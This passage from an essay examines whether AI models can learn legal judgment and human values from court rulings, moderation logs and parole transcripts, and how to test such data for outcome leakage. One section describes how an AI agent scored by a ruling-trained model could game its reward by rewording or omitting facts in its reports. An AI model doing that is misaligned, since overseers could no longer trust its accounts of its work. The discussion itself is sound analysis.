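Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law, in which judges apply rules and have little discretion. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April lecture in which he argued that models learn the formal reasoning in judicial opinions but have no access to the motives behind it. On this view, GPT-4o failed to predict how judges would treat a remorseful general because it had read so little about judges behaving that way.

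After training a model on text, however, developers also train it to follow instructions and to avoid behaviour they disapprove of. This later training could make a model formalist whatever text it had learned from. When Posner and Saran asked GPT to act as an unethical judge, it complied only after generating objections, and surrounded its answer with disclaimers.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides evidence for both explanations. Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. A model that had learned only the official story should have had more trouble abandoning the rules on request, so obedience to instructions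 probably explains much of the models' formalism. But they were only somewhat less formalist when asked to predict judges' decisions, a task that doesn't require them to follow the law themselves. That suggests they also learned an inaccurate account of how judges behave.

Differences between companies' models also point to later training. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised whether to keep or break a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The companies presumably train their models on much of the same public legal writing, so that writing alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

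Text can also teach a model how people really judge. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, found that some models reproduced ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable. In negligence cases, the models gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, as people do, although textbooks emphasise efficiency. This may be consistent with Posner's explanation, because people constantly discuss in writing whether somebody behaved reasonably, but judges seldom write that they felt sorry for a defendant.

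The artificial task may also help explain why the models resembled students, because the briefs concentrate on a legal question and the exercise resembles a law exam. It can't fully explain why the models differed from judges, who had almost the same materials. But the judges had less than an hour, and some of their departures from the law may have been slips that a machine wouldn't make.

Posner and Saran did not train models on different kinds of text and compare the results in either of their studies. Their findings fit the idea that models learn to judge from the way judges write, but can't separate this from the effects of later training.

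### Deciding, defending and endorsing

Even a perfect learner would need a target. That target could be what people do when they decide, what they can defend in public, or what they would endorse after careful thought. These can lead to three different results in the same case.

A judge in the war crimes experiment might reverse the conviction of Horvat, the remorseful general, because his regret makes prison seem too harsh. The same judge would have upheld the conviction of Vuković, the defiant one. In the ruling, the judge writes that the law requires help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes and that Horvat's was not. But Vuković gave essentially the same help, so this argument would free him too. If later shown both versions, the judge might conclude that the two men were equally guilty and that remorse should only shorten the sentence.

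| What the machine learns | Horvat, who showed remorse | Vuković, who showed none |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge does | Acquit | Convict |
| What the judge can defend in public | Acquit | Acquit |
| What the judge would endorse on reflection | Convict, with a shorter sentence | Convict, with a full sentence |

An archive would contain only Horvat's acquittal and the argument about specific direction. It wouldn't record what the judge would have done with Vuković, so a machine couldn't learn from it whether to acquit him. It also wouldn't include the shorter sentence, because the judges in the experiment could only uphold or reverse the conviction.

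What the judge would endorse is also the hardest of the three to establish. The judge might think it over and decide that a remorseful man should go free, or that the argument about specific direction was right. Two judges might reflect with equal care and still disagree.

The best target depends on the purpose. A lawyer who wants to know a client's chances needs to know what judges do, including what they do out of sympathy. A government office that uses a machine to decide claims must be able to justify the results to the people affected. The main aim of value learning is to learn what people would endorse, and the question is whether written reasons or decisions alone are closer to that.

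### The case for written reasons

Written reasons leave out motives that the decider would disown. In Sommers and Norton's experiment on jury selection, a juror's race affected people's choices but rarely appeared in their reasons. A machine that learned only from their choices would predict them better if it used race. A machine that learned the stated reason as a rule and applied it to everyone would treat Black and white jurors alike. Most participants would probably prefer the second machine to one that copied their choices. A machine that predicted the biased choice and then attached a respectable explanation would be no improvement, because it wouldn't use the reason to decide.

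GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident case looks good from this point of view, because people with the same case get the same answer. Posner and Saran argue that this doesn't make such a model a better judge. They say GPT-4o decided like students, and nobody thinks students would make better judges than professionals. But a student can be a worse judge overall and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable.

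The psychologist Fiery Cushman offers a less obvious defence in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, not from working out how to get what they want. These influences can still contain useful information. Someone who follows a local custom for preparing a food may avoid being poisoned without knowing that the food is dangerous. Cushman argues that when people invent a reason for what they did and come to believe it, they turn some of this information into beliefs and desires they can use in later reasoning. He calls the invented reason a useful fiction because it can improve the next decision even though it did not produce the original action.

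A judge who has heard hundreds of housing disputes might feel uneasy about a lease, rule for the tenant, and only then write that the landlord had hidden an important term. That explanation may still correctly identify what experience had taught the judge to notice. A machine could then apply the same reasoning to a phone contract. Cushman compares rationalization to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a machine infers goals from behaviour. On this account, the judge has already done some of the inference that a machine would need to do to learn human values.

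This defence depends on how good the habit is. A prosecutor who has absorbed a prejudice can also invent a reason for acting on it and come to believe that reason. The machine would then learn a false belief about jurors, or a rule that looks sound but that the prosecutor would never have thought of without the prejudice.

Having to give public reasons may also improve how people behave. The political theorist Jon Elster, who studied the 18th-century assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions, described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy" in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998). Speakers who want something for selfish reasons have to argue that it would be good for everyone. If they abandon a principle when it becomes inconvenient, they look like opportunists. A principle that fits their interests too neatly also arouses suspicion, so they may have to ask for something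 less selfish than they wanted.

Judges are under similar pressure, because a judge who relies on a general principle to help a sympathetic tenant may have to apply it to an unpleasant one next year. An archive of reasons is therefore partly a record of commitments that others can hold the writers to, even if the writers made them from bad motives. But publicity can also make a reason more respectable without making it more thoughtful. Elster noted that meeting in private made it easier for the American delegates to change their minds, while the public debates in France encouraged speakers to play to the audience.

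John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) proposes that AI models learn from legal texts what loyalty to a person requires. Nobody can specify in advance what a machine should do in every situation, and people who draft contracts have the same difficulty. The law deals with it partly through broad standards. A *fiduciary duty*, for instance, requires a trustee or financial adviser to put the client's interests first, and courts have applied it to many situations that no client foresaw. Nay also argues that in a democracy law is a more legitimate source of values than the preferences of a company's staff, because citizens can contest and change it.

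Posner and Saran report that, in a later study, Nay found that GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 78% of court outcomes on fiduciary duties, compared with 27% for an older model, Curie. This is some evidence that models were learning the standard. But Nay built the test from court opinions, written by judges who had already decided whether the duty was breached. GPT-3.5 may have scored higher partly because it was better at recognising how judges describe a disloyal adviser.

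More recent proposals rely less on inferring values from past cases. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for want them to. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest using law as a set of rules for AI systems to obey, a source of methods for interpreting unclear instructions, and a model for arrangements that create trust and cooperation. A law against fraud can guide an AI system whether or not the judges who applied it were honest about their motives, but the system still has to recognise fraud that nobody has yet labelled as fraud.

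### When nobody has found the facts

A model trained on legal rulings learns norms from cases whose facts are already settled. In *Moffatt*, the norm is roughly that a company must compensate a customer who reasonably relied on its misleading statement. The ruling treats Moffatt's reliance as a fact, but a new complaint would contain only a screenshot, the time of a booking and a request for a refund. A model might learn the norm perfectly from the ruling and still be poor at judging when such evidence is enough. The model of the imaginary injury tribunal had this problem, and did no better than chance when given a neutral doctor's reports.

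One solution is to divide the work. In many trials, a jury decides what happened and a judge explains the law. A developer could similarly use rulings to teach a machine the norms, and rely on human investigators or a separate model trained on evidence to establish the facts. General-purpose models also learn a lot about customers and airlines from other sources, so they don't depend on rulings for everything.

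The car accident study divided the work this way. An imaginary judge, who had heard the case before falling ill, gave GPT-5 findings of fact, including the injuries, the value of the damages and where the friends had lived. GPT-5 then applied the law without a mistake. Its score doesn't show whether it could have worked out those facts from conflicting witnesses.

The division also fails when a single word covers both the facts and a value judgment, as "reasonable" does. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) summarises an argument that judging can't be reduced to computation because legal rules rest on values that people dispute and revise. One difficulty, which Alston and Lehr call "imprecision", is that even agreed facts may not settle which side of a legal line a case falls on. Arbel's results give some reason for optimism because they suggest that models can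 learn a sense of what is reasonable from ordinary people, though that sense may differ from the one a court would apply.

### Mercy and other unwritten reasons

Rulings leave out motives that the decider would disown, which is an advantage, but they also leave out motives that the decider could defend. The reluctance to cap Parker's damages may be an example. It is a respectable position, since the supreme courts of 14 American states have struck down such caps. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, after the experiment. Yet the opinions of the South Dakota judges who avoided the cap discuss where the friends lived and where the journey began, so a model trained on them would learn nothing about whether an injured person deserves full compensation.

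Mercy may be especially easy to lose. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that good judging takes certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice" (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, 2026). If a judge exercises such a virtue by noticing something about the person in court, but then writes only about the law, a model trained on the text will learn the legal knowledge and not the virtue.

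Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that models lack a sense of balance. The models could apply rules and ideas of justice, but unlike people, they did not weigh one against the other. Showing them precedents or requiring them to give reasons had little effect. Rulings are a poor source for learning how to weigh rules against justice, because a judge who has stretched a rule to avoid an unfair result will usually write that the rule, properly understood, required the decision.

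A defender of written reasons can answer that judges should openly defend any consideration that is defensible. Mercy that nobody has to explain tends to go to people whom judges find appealing. The law also provides for mercy officially, through sentencing and pardons for example, and a judge who thinks a damages cap is unjust can sometimes rule that it is unconstitutional. This answer is convincing in Horvat's case, because a machine that convicted both generals and gave the remorseful one a shorter sentence would have lost nothing worth keeping.

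It is less convincing where convention keeps writers from mentioning a legitimate influence. Chinese judges read precedents carefully but mostly didn't mention them, and that doesn't make precedent a shameful motive. Some considerations are also hard to put into a rule. A judge may be right to believe that a particular defendant has changed, but be unable to explain how anyone else could recognise the signs.

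Models can do well where judges have wide discretion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. If most of the differences between judges are arbitrary, this is an improvement. But the measure counts any departure from the average as an error, so a judge who gave an unusually light sentence for a good reason would score worse than a model that missed the reason.

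### Better descriptions instead of better behaviour

The risks grow when a machine learns by acting and receiving rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model on rulings to estimate how acceptable some conduct was, then uses its scores to reward an AI agent. If the model scores a description of what the agent did, the agent can earn a higher score by behaving better or by producing a better description, and the description is often easier to change.

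If the model from the imaginary injury tribunal scored an assistant that writes up claims, the assistant could raise its score from 12 to 92 out of 100 by adding the word "credible", even though the injuries would be the same. A capable agent would probably find less obvious methods. It might omit an awkward date, describe a guess as a finding, or learn which details courts tend to mention when they approve of someone.

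Models can change a justification without changing the decision. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide Horvat's case in the manner of a legal realist. It upheld the conviction every time, as before, but now supported it with remarks about the realities of modern warfare. This shows that a change in the stated reasons need not reflect a change in anything else, though it isn't an example of a model gaming a reward, since none was on offer. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner said of models that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

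Developers could score the messages the agent sent and the payments it made instead of its own description of what it did, or let an opponent challenge that description, as happens in court. This should help a great deal if the log is complete. But a scoring model trained on polished rulings will be least reliable when it reads raw logs. The change would remove an incentive to write misleading descriptions but make the problem of unsettled facts more important.

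### Telling values from mistakes

A deeper difficulty is that people with different values can make the same decisions and write the same reasons. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who avoided the cap, nine wrote that Parker and Rodgers lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, but the law goes by where they lived when the accident happened. There are several possible explanations, each implying different values. The judges may simply have got the timing wrong. They may have wanted Parker to be fully compensated and been less careful with an argument that led there. Or they may have thought that a flexible legal test allowed them to consider where the friends lived at the time of the lawsuit.

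In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how general this problem is. They represent a person's behaviour as a policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The policy results from a reward function *R*, which measures how much the person values each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions, including any mistakes the person tends to make. An observer who knows *π* has to infer a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = *π*.

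Many very different pairs satisfy this equation:

- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what *π* specifies.
- The person always does the worst thing by their own standards, and hates doing what *π* specifies.
- The person values nothing and follows *π* automatically.

Observing more behaviour can't rule any of these out, because each fits everything the person would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help either. Describing any of these odd pairs takes hardly more information than describing *π* itself, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of human values and biases is likely to be more complicated.

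Written reasons don't solve the problem, even though they state what the person was trying to do, because writing is also an action and *π* already includes it. A judge who writes that the friends lived in different states may be sincere, or may want full compensation for Parker and also want to appear to follow the law. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to assume something about when people make mistakes and when they tell the truth, such as that people's regrets usually identify real errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that behaviour alone can't supply them.

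People nevertheless work out one another's values every day. When a beginner loses a queen at chess, we assume it was a mistake, not that the beginner wanted to lose. We can do this because we share many assumptions about how people think, and a language model may have picked up many of the same assumptions from what people write. Using them is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

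Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. A judge who confused the date of the lawsuit with the date of the accident would almost certainly agree, if told, that this was an error. The case of a judge who knowingly avoided the cap is harder. A formalist would call this an error, while a legal realist might say that the judge prevented an injustice. Posner and Saran adopt the formalist definition to compare GPT-5 with the judges, though they doubt that it is completely right. A developer who trains a machine to avoid such "errors" has to choose between these views.

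## How to test such data and collect better

The two imaginary injury tribunals left identical archives, even though injuries decided most claims in one and made no difference in the other. To tell such tribunals apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the archive, such as an earlier description of the same cases, a description by someone else, or people willing to decide the cases again.

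### Tests for leakage

The most direct test is to train one model on descriptions written before the decision and another on later descriptions of the same cases, then compare their accuracy, as Medvedeva and colleagues did with Strasbourg cases. If the model trained on later descriptions is much more accurate, the decision may have leaked into them, though new evidence that arrived in between could also explain the gap. If the case files survive, researchers can delete the late-emerging facts from the later descriptions and repeat the comparison. Any remaining gap is harder to explain without leakage.

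If no earlier description exists, an outsider can write one from the original material without knowing the decision. It should match the length and format of the decider's record. If a model trained on the decider's records does much worse on the outsider's versions, it has probably learned something about how deciders write. But it may do worse simply because the outsider's style is new to it, and a second outsider helps to check this. If a model trained on one outsider's descriptions does nearly as well on the other's, ordinary differences in style can't explain why a model trained on the decider's records does much worse on the outsiders' descriptions.

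An easier test uses only the archive. The developer lists parts of the record that shouldn't bear on the outcome, such as its word count, the order of its headings or a stock opening paragraph, and trains a model on those alone. Gururangan and colleagues did something similar when they hid the captions. If the model predicts outcomes clearly better than it would by always choosing the more common one, that suggests a problem, though the cause can be innocent. For example, serious complaints may produce longer records and also succeed more often. If the model does no better than guessing, the developer can rule out a problem only in the parts tested.

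Agreement between independent deciders puts a rough limit on how accurate a forecast can be. The developer asks a second person, drawn from the same pool as the first, to decide each case from the same material without knowing the first decision. Suppose a share *m* of the pool would take the majority view of a particular case. Two randomly chosen deciders agree on that case with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)², and the best possible guess about either of them is right with probability *m*. For a given overall rate of agreement *a*, the average of *m* is highest when *m* is the same in every case. The maximum accuracy is then

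(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

At the injury tribunal whose judges decide out of sympathy, two judges would agree 63% of the time, so the limit is 75.5%, just above the true ceiling of 75%. If they agreed 80% of the time, the limit would be about 89%. A model that scores clearly above the limit is probably getting information from the decision, but one that scores below it may be too. The limit doesn't apply if the model's input shows who decided each case, because the model can learn that one judge is strict and another lenient. It also doesn't apply if the original decider saw more than the second one did.

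The most expensive test uses two groups of fresh deciders. One group reads only the record, without the decision or the reasons, and the other reads the original material. If the first group agrees with the original decider much more often than the second does, the record probably reveals the decision. The gap could also arise because the original decider noticed something missing from the original material, such as a witness's hesitation, and described it in the record. People can also miss clues that a model finds across thousands of cases, as the students who read Strasbourg rulings may have done.

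### An audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A discussion site wants to train a model on its moderators' logs. It picks 400 past decisions about reported posts, 200 to remove the post and 200 to leave it up, and it still has every post. Unlike the platforms that report to the EU's database, it also has a log for each post that stayed up. After each decision, the moderator wrote a log of a few sentences describing the post.

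An auditor deletes every explicit mention of the decision from the logs and divides the 400 cases into five groups of 80. The auditor trains one model on the logs and another on the posts from four groups, then has each model predict the decisions in the fifth. The auditor repeats this with each group held out in turn, so that both models predict every case. The auditor also tests each model on the other kind of text.

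| | Tested on logs | Tested on posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on logs | 372 right (93%) | 228 right (57%) |
| Trained on posts | 300 right (75%) | 284 right (71%) |

The model trained and tested on logs scored 93%, which is the figure a developer would normally report. That score could mean that most cases were easy, or that the decision can be inferred from the logs.

The 71% shows how well a model can forecast when it is trained on 320 posts and tested on posts. Leakage may not explain all of the difference from 93%. Logs are short and use a standard vocabulary, so a model may need fewer of them to learn the same thing.

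**The model trained on logs and tested on posts** scored 57%, barely better than guessing. This test matches how the site would use the model. The other model got 71% from the posts, so they do contain useful information. Either the log model relies on the moderators' writing habits or it can't handle slang and misspellings. If it had scored about 70%, the logs would have been a reasonable substitute for posts, regardless of what they leaked.

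The model **trained on posts and tested on logs** can't have learned how moderators write logs. It can only use features that also matter in posts, such as threats. It scores 75% on logs, which is close to its score on posts, and the difference could be chance. A score of 90% would have suggested that moderators exaggerate those features, for example by describing a borderline remark as a threat if they removed it and as a joke if they didn't.

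To find out whether slang is the problem, the auditor pays outsiders to describe each post in the style of a log without telling them the decision. The log model gets 66% of these descriptions right. The change of style accounts for about 9 points of the fall from 93% to 57%, leaving 27 points unexplained. Moderators could also see a user's past warnings, which the outsiders couldn't, but the log model's scores are almost the same on the 150 posts from new accounts with no history, at 92% with the logs and 66% with the outsiders' descriptions.

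The other tests support the same conclusion. The length of the log alone predicts 74% of the decisions, because moderators write more about posts they remove, while the length of the post predicts only 52%. A second moderator, who sees the post and the account's history, agrees with the first 78% of the time, which limits a forecast's accuracy to about 87%. The log model exceeds that limit by more than sampling error is likely to explain. A third moderator, who reads only the log, agrees with the first 89% of the time.

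The site should train its model on posts. It could still use the log model to sort old logs, or teach the post model to write a log as part of its answer. None of these tests measures whether the moderators removed the right posts.

### Records from before the verdict

Medvedeva and McBride accept that developers may train a model on published rulings, provided they test it on text its users would have. Someone thinking of applying to the Strasbourg court has only their own version of events, probably in their own language, while a law firm has its written submissions. The best pre-decision record therefore depends on who will use the model. Asking users for the facts can bring the original problem back. One system for fair-trial cases predicts the outcome from the user's answers to questions, some of which only a judge can settle.

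For appeals, the lower court's ruling is a natural choice of input, and Denmark publishes its Supreme Court's cases together with the lower courts' decisions. Medvedeva and McBride list two studies that predicted appeals this way, with modest results. One had an F-score of 0.57 and the other a Matthews correlation of 0.37. These rulings lean towards the lower court's own verdict, and they cover only disputes that somebody chose to appeal.

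Filings from ordinary lawsuits give each side's account in its own words. A brief may leave out the client's worst facts, so a dataset needs the other side's reply as well. Filings also cover disputes that never reach a ruling. In Lera and colleagues' collection of American civil cases, 34% settled. Cases of intermediate predictability settled most often, so the cases missing from an archive of rulings are not a random sample.

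In a hearing, the two sides can answer each other before anyone announces a result. *LaCour!* (2023), for example, is a resource for studying argument in hearings at the European Court of Human Rights. A recording keeps the pauses and tone of voice that a transcript loses, but it is harder to anonymise because faces and voices can identify people.

### California's parole hearings

California's parole board produces unusually full records of decisions in progress. A commissioner and a deputy question a prisoner, usually one serving a life sentence, about the crime, the prisoner's conduct since then, and plans for release. A court reporter transcribes everything, and the transcripts average about 20,000 words. Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, proposed using the transcripts to study the people who decide, whereas most machine learning in criminal law tries to predict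 what defendants and prisoners will do.

Their proposal has two parts. "Reconnaissance" looks for factors that seem to influence decisions across thousands of hearings. "Reconsideration" finds individual decisions that differ from those in similar cases, so that a person can review them. Reconsideration could help prisoners who are denied parole, because the governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of denials.

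*Project Recon* (Hong, 2023) covers 34,993 hearings from 2007 to 2019. Trained readers coded 688 transcripts by hand, and language software extracted a smaller set of facts from the whole collection. A statistical model using basic official data and the transcripts' title pages ranked a successful hearing above an unsuccessful one 73% of the time. Adding the extracted facts raised this to 82%.

Hong expresses the effect of each factor as a change in the odds of parole. In 2019 the board granted parole at about 20% of scheduled hearings, or odds of roughly 1 to 4. Doubling those odds would raise the chance to 33%. The figures below adjust for the other factors in the model.

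| Factor | Odds of parole multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Psychologist rates the risk of violence "high" rather than "low" | about 0.05 |
| Victim or victim's representative attends | 0.42 |
| Prosecutor attends | 0.69 |
| Each further year without a disciplinary offence | 1.02 |
| Confirmed job offer | 1.38 |
| Privately hired lawyer | 2.11 |
| Commissioner who grants parole often rather than rarely | 2.8 |

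The last row compares commissioners at the 90th and 10th percentiles of past grant rates, about 34% and 5% of hearings. A prisoner has no control over the commissioner's record or over whether a prosecutor attends. But these are associations, and some may have other explanations. For instance, families may be more willing to pay for a lawyer when the case is strong. The California Legislative Analyst's Office also raised the concern, in *Promoting Equity in Parole Hearing Process* (2023), that prisoners with state-appointed lawyers do worse and may be getting less effective help.

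The psychologist's report is written before the decision, but it already contains a judgment about the prisoner. Hong found that Black prisoners tended to receive higher risk ratings than white prisoners with similar recorded histories. In *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), Young and Pearlman found that Black prisoners were less likely to get parole, and examined the role of professional evaluations. A board that applied the ratings consistently would pass on any bias in them, so a description can be unfair even if it is free of outcome leakage.

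The transcripts can also leak the outcome, because each one ends with the board's decision and its reasons. Software that looks for a job offer may find it in the commissioner's closing explanation, which includes only the facts the commissioner chose to mention. Single words can leak the outcome too. In *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, Laqueur and Venancio studied more than 8,000 transcripts and linked "thank", among other words, to winning parole. Polite prisoners may do better, but a prisoner who has just won parole is also likely to thank the board. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by cutting the transcript before the announcement.

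Cutting the transcript there doesn't remove signs that the board was already leaning one way. Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, cite a study by Siskou and Espinoza that linked parole to a higher share of yes-or-no questions from the board. Commissioners who already favour release may only want to confirm a few details. Good answers early in the hearing could also make longer questions unnecessary. A transcript can't establish how the commissioners reached their decision, because they deliberate in private.

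Büschken and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate prisoners' remorse, evasiveness and other qualities from their statements at parole hearings in Nevada and Kentucky. Five research assistants then read 40 transcripts and judged whether each prisoner showed high or low remorse. Their majority view matched GPT-4.1's in 39. The ratings helped to predict parole, and accounting for them greatly reduced the apparent penalty for a sex offence and changed the apparent effects of race and age. A dataset that omits what prisoners say can therefore mislead researchers about how much the offence itself matters to a parole board.

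Getting such data can be slow and unpleasant. The California prison department refused to release prisoners' race, which delayed Hong's team by about nine months and led to a lawsuit that the team won. An official also asked the team to drop a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity, and recommended the board's own lawyer as a replacement, but the team declined. In Georgia, the parole board's files are confidential state secrets. Some secrecy is justified because the transcripts discuss prisoners' childhoods, mental health and victims.

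The transcripts were also too long for most language models of the time, which could handle only 500 to 1,000 words, so the researchers first used rules to find relevant passages. In one check, the software classified a prisoner's education correctly in 89 of 106 transcripts, and many of its mistakes came from passages that mentioned school or college several times. Current models can read a whole transcript, but someone still has to check what they extract.

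### Correcting the records statistically

A developer who has better records for only some cases can use them to correct the rest by *modelling the writer* as well as the decider. This means estimating how often the writer uses a particular description, given both the real situation and the decision.

Suppose the developer of the injury model gets doctors' reports for 200 of the rulings, 50 from each combination of outcome and wording. In the tribunal where judges decide out of sympathy, about half the claimants in every group turn out to be injured, whether or not the judge wrote "credible". Applying that share to all 1,000 claims gives 500 injured and 500 uninjured people, with 275 successes in each group. Both groups win 55% of the time, so injury makes no difference to the outcome. In the other tribunal, the reports match every description, and injured people win 92% of the time while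 everyone else wins 12%. The medical reports therefore let the developer tell the two tribunals apart, which collecting more rulings alone would not do.

The correction assumes that the reports are accurate and that the developer chose the 200 rulings at random within each group. If reports survive only for bitterly contested claims, judges may have written those rulings more carefully than the rest. The correction also doesn't measure sympathy, which neither the rulings nor the doctors mention.

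Other methods model the decider more closely. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) uses the New York parole board's decisions to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It treats a refusal as a sign of high risk because the board is supposed to consider that risk. The estimates are therefore reliable only if refusals do reflect high risk. Laqueur and Copus, in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2024), used later arrests to study the same board and estimated that it could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the rate of arrests. If so, many of the people it refused were low-risk.

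Arrests are a useful check because the board doesn't write the arrest records. But police miss some crimes. The selective-labels problem also remains, so the estimate relies on the assumption that prisoners the board refused to release resemble released prisoners with similar records.

When a court assigns cases to judges at random, a developer can detect slanted descriptions without an earlier record. Each judge should receive about the same mix of claimants, so if the descriptions depend only on the claimants, lenient and strict judges should call about the same share of injuries credible. Suppose two judges in the sympathy tribunal each receive 500 claims at random, and one grants 70% of them while the other grants 40%. With the tribunal's usual writing habits, the lenient judge calls 66% of the injuries credible and the strict judge 42%.

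Dividing the difference in descriptions by the difference in decisions gives 24/30, or 0.8. A decision in the claimant's favour therefore raises the chance of the word "credible" by 80 percentage points, which matches the habits built into the example (90% after a success and 10% after a failure). Economists call this an *instrumental variable* method, and it works here because the lottery changes which decision a claimant gets without changing the claimant.

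The calculation requires that cases be assigned to judges at random and that parties not settle after learning which judge they have. Otherwise, the two sets of rulings won't be comparable. It also requires the two judges to have the same writing habits once they have reached the same decision. This is the weakest assumption, because the lenient judge may be more trusting, and so describe more injuries as credible and grant more claims for that reason. The method can't distinguish such a judge from one who decides first and chooses the words later. In either case, the developer learns that whether a judgment says "credible" depends partly on the judge.

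Hong's comparison of parole commissioners adjusts for the recorded facts of each case but doesn't rely on cases being assigned at random. If some commissioners regularly heard cases that were harder in ways the data don't capture, part of the difference between commissioners would come from the cases.

### When software drafts the record

AI tools now draft rulings, police reports and clinical notes. Whether this increases or reduces leakage depends largely on what the tool receives and when. If it summarises a hearing from a recording before the judge has decided, the verdict can't affect the wording, though the summary may still contain errors and lawyers may start speaking with it in mind. If the judge enters a verdict and asks for supporting reasons, as judges in Shenzhen do, the tool can easily describe the facts in a way that fits the verdict.

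For police reports drafted from audio, it also matters when the recording ends. A draft based on audio of the whole stop can include a knife that the officer found at the end. A draft based only on audio from before the search would be a better source for learning whether the officer had good grounds to search, because it can't include what the search found. Even then, an officer who knows that software will draft the report from the audio can say aloud that someone looks suspicious. A clinical note has a similar problem if the doctor settles on a diagnosis early in the consultation and then asks questions to confirm it.

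Software could also make leakage more uniform. The patterns that revealed the answers in crowd workers' sentences were more consistent in sentences written by GPT-4. If thousands of judges use the same tool to support their verdicts, a model might need fewer examples to learn to recognise the verdict.

The largest experiment so far with such a tool in courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third only the general course.

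Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 1,848 a year, or 6.3%, at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the opinions were no harder to read. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing. The specific training led them to ask more often for summaries and improvements to their text, and less often for whole passages or answers to open-ended legal questions.

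This is good evidence that the tool helped courts get through their work, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions of facts became more or less slanted. Appeals are a poor measure of slant if higher courts usually accept the trial judge's findings. A ruling whose facts fit the verdict perfectly may also be easy to read and be rated highly for quality. A request for a summary could come before or after the judge has chosen a winner.

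A researcher could use the experiment to test this directly, by training one model to predict verdicts from the facts sections written by judges with JudgeGPT and another from the same number written by judges without it. Judges were given the tool by lottery, so the two groups should have faced similar cases. If the first model predicted verdicts much more accurately, the tool probably made the descriptions more revealing, or at least more uniform. The researcher could then check the chat logs that Mehmood and colleagues collected to see whether this happened mostly when judges had told JudgeGPT the result they wanted.

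Courts could make such tests routine by saving a dated draft of the facts before the judge decides and keeping every later version. Comparing the versions from before and after the decision would show which facts the judge added, dropped or reworded in each case. Judges may well object, since the drafts would also show when they changed their minds, and losing parties would want to read them. A court could limit access to approved researchers, or release the drafts only after the time for appeal had passed.
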